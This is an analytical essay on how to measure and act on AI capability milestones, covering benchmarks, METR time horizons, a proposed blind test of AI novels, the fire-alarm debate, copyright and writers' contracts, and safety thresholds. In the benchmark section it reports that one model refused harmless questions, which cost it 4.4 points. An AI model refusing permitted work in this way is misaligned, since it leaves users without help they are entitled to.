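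Marcus's objection to the Vitor bet holds up better, because he had set out his standard in June 2022, before Alexander first claimed victory. Alexander had complained that whenever a bigger model succeeds, critics find slightly harder tasks and say that those are the ones that need true intelligence. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that what mattered was "the replicability of the general phenomena", not success or failure on particular prompts. He applied the same standard in 2025, so it is hard to argue that he moved the goalposts then.

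His complaints about the test would also apply to people. Schools don't give students ten tries at every exam question, and a teacher would discount a perfect score from a student who had seen the questions in advance.

His answer to the third question is weaker. He predicted that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but did not define "easy". In 2025 he found half a dozen in less than an hour. If a teenager needs an afternoon to find one in January 2028, both men could claim to be right. To avoid this, someone with no stake in the answer could write a fixed number of new prompts, and the pictures could be graded by people who don't know who drew them.

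### When a pass shows that the test was weak

The skeptics' best reply is that people often learn how good a test is only when something passes it. To use invented figures, someone in 1989 might have given a machine with general intelligence a 90 percent chance of beating the chess champion, and a machine without it a 5 percent chance. A win would then be 18 times as likely with general intelligence as without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 18. After learning that fast search is enough, the same person might raise the second figure to 85 percent, which reduces the ratio to about 1.06. This revision is honest, because the original 5 percent was an estimate and Deep Blue's win showed that it was far too low.

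Skeptics about language models can make the same reply. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* lists AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with long-standing problems in biology, but maintains that models which appear to understand language may not understand it as people do. That may be true, but the objection is useful only if skeptics identify something that a system with humanlike understanding would do and current models don't.

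A critic who calls a test weak also needs a reason other than the fact that a machine passed it. Otherwise every pass would count against the test, and no machine could ever demonstrate ability by passing one. Deep Blue's critics could point to how it chose its moves and to everything else it could not do, and Marcus could point to the bear with the wrong number of heads.

Finally, if passing a test turns out to be weak evidence that a machine has general intelligence, earlier failures were weak evidence against it. By the 1989 figures, a machine with general intelligence had a 10 percent chance of losing to the champion and a machine without it had a 95 percent chance, so a loss looked like strong evidence that the machine lacked general intelligence. The revised figures lower the 95 percent to 15, which makes a loss very weak evidence. Similarly, anyone who would attribute an AI's Pulitzer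 to a careless jury should give little weight to the fact that no AI is known to have won one.

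## What makes a capability indicator resolvable

Skeptics who discount a milestone are often right that it was a poor test, but they seldom describe a good one. A good capability indicator has an answer that informed people would agree on and that depends mainly on what the models can do. The question of whether a machine's novel will win the Pulitzer in 2030 meets only the first condition, because the result will depend largely on the prize's rules.

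### Seven conditions

Decision analysts check the wording of a question with the clairvoyance test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but has no opinions, and the question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example that fails. The driverless taxi company might issue a press release, get a testing permit and carry a paying passenger in three different months, and the clairvoyant would not know which event counts. A question about a "Pulitzer-caliber" novel also fails, because the clairvoyant could see every page and every reader's reaction and would still have to ask whose opinion mattered.

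Question writers can approximate the test by inventing ten outcomes, including some awkward ones, and having two informed strangers score them separately. If the strangers disagree, the question's wording needs to be revised.

An indicator also needs someone to publish the result. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends numerical data that a reliable body publishes regularly, with a fallback in case it stops. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a question that had no fallback. Forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models' persuasive abilities from medium to high during 2025, and the median estimate was 40 percent. In April OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework, so the question never resolved, regardless of how persuasive the models had become.

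The question should also specify the system and how much human help it gets. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. On the study's strictest score, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5 percent at high reasoning effort and 63.1 percent at low effort. Two people could therefore test the same model in good faith and get scores 17 points apart because of one setting. Human help, such as picking one draft out of a hundred, can make a larger difference.

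No outsider should be able to withdraw the AI's access to the test. Prize committees and chart companies can do so at any time. A researcher who commissions the test doesn't depend on them, but still depends on the company that runs the model. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but their results don't include it because Google retired it and redirected requests to its successor before the final tests. Anyone who wants to recheck a result years later needs the stored outputs or a model whose files are public.

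An indicator's result should rise when models improve and shouldn't move much for other reasons. Ribbons at the Colorado State Fair failed this condition badly. Test scores usually do better, but not always. On Kelly's strictest score, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 finished 4.6 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from a lower tier. Refusals to answer harmless questions lowered Opus's score by 4.4 points. Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense when measuring how useful a model is, but a refusal is poor evidence that the model couldn't have answered.

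A result is more trustworthy if someone can repeat the test. A lab can average out luck by running the same task many times, which isn't possible with a jury that meets only once.

A score on a scale also provides more information than a single event, because forecasters can learn from it before anything dramatic happens. In April and May 2026, the LEAP forecasting panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. If the panel had forecast only the year in which AI would reach eight hours, which the median expert put at 2030, the new result would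 have shown much less about the panel's accuracy.

### Computer-checked mathematics

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by around 2050. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

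When a proof is written in a formal language, hardly anyone has to take it on trust, because a small computer program can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result is the same whether a professor or a machine wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, but this is much less work than checking the whole argument.

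The problem's official wording also helped. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, two of which allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under such a force. Without that wording, critics could have said that the proof solved an easier problem that didn't count.

But the proof doesn't show who came up with the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A forecast that AI would produce a valid proof resolves as Yes either way, but a judge would need the prompts and logs to resolve a forecast that AI would do so without borrowing a mathematician's unpublished idea. A question about winning the prize would also still be open, because the institute waits at least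 two years after publication before it pays.

An open problem has some of the weaknesses of a prize. It can be solved for the first time only once, and a published proof doesn't show how many other problems the agents attempted without success. But anyone can see that the researchers' forecast was wrong by more than two decades, whereas people may never agree on whether the same survey's forecasts for songs and novels were early or late.

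### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so it has the repeatability and scale that a single theorem lacks. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When forecasters took the 2025 survey that included the persuasion question, the best score was 2 percent, though OpenAI's o3 soon raised it to 24 percent. Epoch AI reports that the forecasters' median prediction for the end of the year was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent.

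The benchmark's hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not which of two strong models is better or how fast they are improving.

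Contamination can spoil a benchmark sooner. If the questions and answers appear in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer without being able to work it out. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. Withholding questions reduces this risk, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

Companies can also tune their models to a test without seeing the answers. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and that Anthropic often led its announcements with its score. A higher score may then reflect practice at that type of problem more than general programming skill. Between 5 and 10 percent of the questions are probably faulty, so even a perfect programmer might not score 100 percent.

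Scores on small question sets vary a lot by chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a forecast for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a top score of 14 percent in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, but a commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems. With so few problems, the model's underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. The question also resolves to the highest score on any set of problems, and the sets change, so one easy set could lock in a high answer.

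High averages can conceal unreliable performance, the main subject of Kelly's study. The researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and asked each model every question six times. They used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The last column below shows what that figure would be if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

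| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16, if every try had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

Astra and Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart on all 16. The models score much higher than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

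These figures overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time, but each person answered it only once, so there is no human comparison for the strict score, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

### Time horizons

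METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids a fixed ceiling by measuring the difficulty of tasks in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

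P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. For 80 percent reliability, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a horizon of 40 hours is that reliable only on tasks of up to ten.

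METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year.

The scale has no upper limit, but METR keeps running out of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a result of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The title of the November update,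 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are again estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent check by ErnestScribbler (2026), suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Changing the treatment of human times moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 40 hours might really be 17 or 92. A factor of 2.3 is only a little over four months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. This error therefore matters less for a question about when AI will reach 40 hours than for one about what a particular model can do in a week.

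Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

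The largest dispute is over what the horizons imply about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives those internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Some of the gap may be due to how people measured the time, because METR's contractors are new to each project and an employee who knows the code could need far less time for the same job. But METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its agents did worse on messier ones. The horizon is a good indicator of progress on well-specified software tasks, but it probably overstates the length of the jobs people could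 hand to a machine.

### Work tasks with human judges

METR's scoring is mostly automatic, and METR found that agents score substantially lower when people assess the whole product instead. Two indicators from 2025 still use human judges but hold nearly everything else fixed.

OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For each task, other experts in the same occupation compare a professional's work with a model's without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model won or tied slightly less than half the time. The experts agreed with one another in only about 71 percent of cases, but much of this noise averages out over hundreds of tasks.

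The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has a harder standard. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and games, each paired with the freelancer's finished work. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best system met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), apparently referring to the index, put the failure rate at over 95 percent in April. The models that both indexes tested at the time are now several generations old, so these early scores are a poor guide to December 2026.

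A newer test supports the general pattern. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

METR tried something similar in its November update by having models design new AI evaluations for its staff to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. A yes-or-no milestone would therefore resolve No, even though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on METR's graded scale in a year.

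### A test for the Pulitzer-caliber novel

Novels will always need human judges, but a test can fix the other conditions, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do. "AI writes a Pulitzer-caliber novel" could become a set of instructions:

1. The organizers name one version of a model, its settings, its tools and a spending limit for each novel.
2. They give it a one-sentence brief for a novel of 60,000 to 100,000 words about American life, the subject that the Pulitzer fiction award prefers. Nobody supplies a plot.
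3. The model may revise its own work until the budget runs out. No person edits, suggests changes or restarts it.
4. The organizers run the model a number of times that they announced beforehand, and every result goes to readers. A refusal, an unfinished book or a book that copies published text counts as a loss.
5. Novelists who have won a major national prize or been finalists for one write books to the same brief. They receive a fee, plus a bonus for each reader who prefers their book.
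6. The organizers pair AI and human novels at random and typeset them identically.
7. Paid readers finish both books in a pair and choose the better one. Only then do they guess which book AI wrote.
8. Before the first run, the organizers publish the pass mark and the method of calculation.

The clairvoyant could now answer the question without asking for clarification. The instructions also fix weaknesses in earlier tests and bets. The model must come up with its own idea for a book, and no one can pick the best of two hundred drafts to submit. The bonus gives the novelists a reason to do their best, and the readers' guesses show whether the blinding worked.

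The choice of novelists largely sets the standard that "Pulitzer-caliber" set in the original wording. The same score against recent graduates of writing programs would support a much weaker claim. Prizewinners would be hard to recruit. Their manuscripts would also lack the editing that published winners normally receive, so the test is a little easier than competing with the finished books that a prize jury reads.

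### How many readers and books

If readers choose the AI novels 50 percent of the time, the model is level with the novelists. Twenty comparisons wouldn't be enough to distinguish that model from one whose novels win only 40 percent of the time. The weaker model would still win at least ten comparisons about a quarter of the time, and the stronger one would win fewer than ten about 41 percent of the time.

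The usual calculation limits the chance of passing the weaker model to 2.5 percent and gives the stronger one an 80 percent chance of passing. The corresponding values from the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of comparisons is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4))² ≈ 190

The pass mark would be 90 wins out of 190. Medical researchers use the same reasoning to test whether a cheap drug is worse than an expensive one by more than a set margin. A narrower margin requires many more comparisons, about 780 to distinguish 50 percent from 45.

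These must be independent comparisons, each with a new reader and two new books. If ten people read the same pair, their verdicts overlap, because some books are simply better than others. With m readers for each pair, the total rises to about

190 × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r measures how strongly readers of the same pair agree, from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement. The table uses approximate values from the imitation experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose readers judged only short excerpts.

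| Readers per pair | Pairs of novels needed, general readers (r = 0.1) | Pairs of novels needed, trained writers (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 |
| 5 | 54 | 114 |
| 10 | 37 | 105 |
| 20 | 28 | 100 |

The trained writers need more books because they agree with each other, so the tenth opinion on a pair adds little to the first nine. Even with unlimited trained readers, the organizers would need 95 pairs. A famous jury that reads three AI novels can't make up for the missing pairs, however carefully it reads. Extra verdicts also add less if each reader judges several pairs, because one person's tastes then affect several verdicts.

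Two 80,000-word novels take almost 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If ten general readers judged each of 37 pairs, the reading would take nearly 4,000 hours. If a novel cost $20,000 and readers earned $30 an hour, the test would cost about $860,000 before bonuses and computing. Using 5,000-word stories would cut the reading to 40 minutes per comparison, but it wouldn't show whether a model can sustain a novel.

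### What the protocol leaves out

The result would apply only to one model under one budget. A model that failed might pass with ten times the money or with an editor. Many people also care more about what a novelist and a model can do together. A model as good as the novelists would fail one time in five by bad luck, so a single failure wouldn't show that a model lacks the ability.

Readers who see only one AI novel each can't notice that all 37 have the same kind of heroine and the same kind of ending, though people who read and discussed many of them would notice quickly. The organizers could give some readers several of the model's books, but that would no longer measure which of two books is better.

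The protocol also measures typical quality, whereas prizes go to exceptional books. A model that writes 36 dull novels and one masterpiece would fail, and so would most good novelists if readers judged them by their average manuscript. The organizers could publish each book's results and have new readers judge the best one again, which would at least show whether its first success was luck.

Some of what people mean by a great novel appears only after years, when readers return to a book or other writers begin to borrow from it. Paid readers who finish two books in two weeks can't observe this, and a Pulitzer jury has to guess at it too. A reader can also prefer one of the two books without thinking that either deserves a prize. People who believe that a great novel must come out of a person's life will reject the result whatever the score.

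## Which indicators people act on

The result of a well-run test of AI novels matters only if somebody faces a decision that depends on it, even if every informed person accepts the result. The 2025 forecasting survey whose persuasion question never resolved also shows that test scores may have little effect on the public. Epoch AI reports that the survey's 421 forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of that year. The actual figure was about 0.6 percent, up from roughly 0.4.

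AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5 to 72.6 percent. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly twice the forecast. Spending on AI had grown much faster than public worry about it. The forecasters were mostly followers of AI news, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something like human extinction. They may have assumed that the public would react to progress as they did.

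### The fire alarm argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that no event would ever signal to everyone that it was time to act. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. If students in groups of three had acted independently at that rate, at least one would have reported it in 98 percent of groups, but in five of the eight groups no one did. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10 percent of the time.

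Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wanted to look frightened, so everyone acted calm and took the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. He thought an alarm still gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. The equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, would be an event after which anyone could say AGI was imminent without embarrassment.

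Yudkowsky expected no clear sign that AGI was near, partly because even the inventors of a technology misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. AI researchers judge the distance by how hard their work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Yudkowsky also argued that the first impressive feats machines achieve tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. A skeptic can therefore always reply that the task was easier than it looked, as skeptics did with chess. He concluded that the signs would remain arguable until AGI existed, so anyone waiting for a clear one would wait too long.

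### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) agrees that people are less cautious when others are watching, but argues that fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky described and that groups seldom need anything like one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors didn't leave even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, many of them increasingly nervous, and left readily when someone in a vest told them to. Two films and a collection of tweets about ignored alarms are only anecdotal evidence, but they are enough to show that an alarm doesn't reliably stop a group from feeling too embarrassed to act.

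Grace suggests several reasons why fire alarms work when they do. They wake people who are asleep, and the noise is unbearable. Someone who already suspects a fire can give the alarm, rather than their own fear, as the reason to leave. In schools and dormitories, an authority has decided beforehand that everyone must leave. People who aren't worried by the smoke can also commit in advance to leaving if the alarm sounds.

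Without a fire alarm, a group usually becomes concerned in steps. One person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another gets up to look, and the rest adjust their views. Grace sees a similar pattern in history. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, began with a few people and grew until the Asilomar conference, though other scientists objected to the end. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, but people were already worried enough to investigate before the report. Japan had still not surrendered three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, perhaps the least ambiguous alarm in history.

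Events in 2026 give some support to both Grace and Yudkowsky. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. This looks like Grace's gradual process, in which each person who speaks up makes it less awkward for the next. But by early December Congress had passed none of the bills its members had proposed in response to such concerns, and Yudkowsky could reply that the process is too slow.

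Grace also observes that people build fire alarms. They decide how much smoke should set one off and write the rule about leaving when it sounds. Nobody looks frightened for writing such a rule long before a fire. An AI company or a government could likewise choose a test result, and a response to it, before any model reaches that result.

### What the ribbon set in motion

Creative milestones have led people to act, but mostly on authorship, pay and contest rules. In September 2022 Jason Allen applied to register copyright in his prizewinning picture. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that he did not disclose his use of AI, but that the US Copyright Office already knew about the picture because it had won at the fair. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, so it might have approved one from an unknown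 artist who didn't mention AI.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office then asked for the image Midjourney had generated and the version Allen had edited. It accepted that his edits were new creative work and offered to register them if he gave up any claim to the rest. He declined, so the Office refused to register the picture. It has registered thousands of other works made with AI.

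Allen sued in federal court in Colorado. In August 2025 he asked the judge to overturn the Copyright Office's refusal, citing the prize as evidence of originality. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes the argument that the work "literally won a state art competition". This argument is weak because the jurors judged how the picture looked, while the Office had to determine who was responsible for its look. In the Office's view, Allen gave Midjourney ideas and chose among its pictures, and no amount of effort at either would make him the author of the images it generated.

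The Office asked the court in January 2026 to uphold the refusal. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the middle of the year, according to its case tracker, *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. The case was still open on July 7, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and there seems to have been no ruling since. The Supreme Court has declined to hear another case, Thaler v. Perlmutter, which appears to settle that an AI system can't be an author under US law. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggests that Allen's case may clarify how much protection a person can get for work generated from prompts.

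Whoever wins, the ruling will be weak evidence of what Midjourney could do. The judge has to interpret the word "author" and decide whether the Copyright Office applied it reasonably to the record, and both questions would be the same if a better model had made the picture.

Many people care about authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports that an inquiry into AI drew more than 10,000 comments from all 50 states and 67 countries, including one from a class of middle school students.

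### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, proposed a ban on AI writing or rewriting its members' material before its 2023 strike ended, without waiting for AI to reach a creative milestone. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over*.

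The contract that ended the strike gave the writers much of what they had asked for. According to the WGA's summary, AI can't write or rewrite literary material on projects the contract covers, and AI-generated text can't count as source material. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that a company can't hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite, because the contract treats the writer as the first to work on the script.

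Writers Guild of America (WGA) members approved a successor to their 2023 agreement in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGAE's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The WGA reports that the new agreement, which runs until May 1, 2030, keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one about training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers.

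None of these terms depends on how well AI writes. A studio that hands a writer an AI draft owes the same minimum pay whether the draft is dreadful or good enough to win an Oscar. The terms can therefore last until 2030 without anyone predicting what models will be able to do by then. For the same reason, an excellent AI screenplay would have no effect under the contract until a company tried to use it.

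The Copyright Office had to rule on Allen's application, and the Guild had to negotiate because its contract was expiring. Most people who read about the ribbon had no such decision to make.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A trigger is an indicator value that a named party has tied to a decision in advance. The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks built around triggers, and the European Union's AI Act contains a trigger based on computing power. The table describes the companies' frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025.

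| Trigger | What is measured | Who measures it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI's own improvement | OpenAI | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Similar abilities, plus harmful manipulation of people | Google DeepMind | Stronger security and safeguards, with a review before release |
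| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or to automate AI research | Anthropic | Stronger security and limits on misuse |
| EU AI Act | Computing operations used in training | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | Notification, risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |

All three companies have changed their frameworks as models improved. OpenAI's first version, from 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Epoch AI reports that forecasters in the 2025 survey gave the cybersecurity rating a 60 percent chance of rising that year, the rating for models acting autonomously 65 percent, and the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons 30 percent. All three ratings rose. The rise in the weapons rating was the least expected and the most alarming,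 since a model could be rated "high" for giving meaningful help to someone with only introductory training. OpenAI kept releasing models, with added safeguards, as its framework allowed.

OpenAI dropped persuasion, the closest of the four areas to what writers do. In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The companies were looking at similar models and much the same research, so the choice of what to measure evidently depends a good deal on judgment.

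Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out, as a cautious trigger should require. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that those protections had to meet, to exclude some kinds of insider attack. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good while its rivals continued.

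Each of these changes may have been sensible, since a company learns which tests are useful, and a promise from 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. But the company that a trigger would constrain also writes it, runs the tests and decides when to revise it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has corrected a bad threshold or dropped an inconvenient one.

### A threshold in computing power

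The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, or change the threshold.

Computing power has a big advantage as an indicator because companies plan training runs months ahead. A company can therefore know that a run will cross the threshold before the model exists, whereas it can't test the model's abilities until afterward.

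But the operations needed for a given ability keep falling as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to reach one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ the next, and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after. To keep catching models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by six every year. If they leave it unchanged, dangerous abilities can appear in models below it. As companies spend more on training, models that are no longer remarkable can also exceed it.

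On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms. He reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Most of those models would therefore appear to fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If so, outsiders can't reliably check whether a model crosses a compute threshold without access to the company's records.

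### Proposals to pace the frontier

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and testing by outsiders, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

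That wait is a trigger, and somebody would have to define "much stronger". METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate, but its possible error amounts to more than four months of progress, longer than the wait itself. Regulators could still use the horizon as one sign among several, but a company that disliked the result could easily dispute it.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so release would be the trigger. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit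 how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent rate, METR's horizon would double five times in that period and end up 32 times as long. A threshold that Congress chose to fit the models of December 2026 could be out of date before anyone enforced it.

### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger has to be relevant to the decision. If an AI novel won a Pulitzer, a biosecurity official would learn almost nothing about weapons from it, and the Copyright Office wouldn't learn who wrote the book. By contrast, a studio's use of an AI draft bears directly on what a writer should earn.

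A rule also has to specify who will act and what they will do. The Guild's rule on AI drafts does this by requiring the company to pay the writer as the first writer. Its new rule on training is weaker. The company has to send a notice and the Guild can ask for a discussion, but neither has to agree to anything.

The response must be possible before the danger arrives, which means setting the alarm well below the dangerous level. For an indicator that grows exponentially, the calculation is

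alarm level = dangerous level ÷ (e × 2^((r + g)/d))

where r is how long the response takes, g is the gap between tests, d is the doubling time, and e is the factor by which a test might understate the true value. Suppose a regulator decides that AI able to finish month-long software tasks, or 160 hours of work, would be dangerous without better safeguards. The safeguards take six months to build, and tests happen every three months. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and an error factor of 2.3, the alarm has to sound at 160 ÷ (2.3 × 2^2.5), or about 12 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026 was already around 12 hours.

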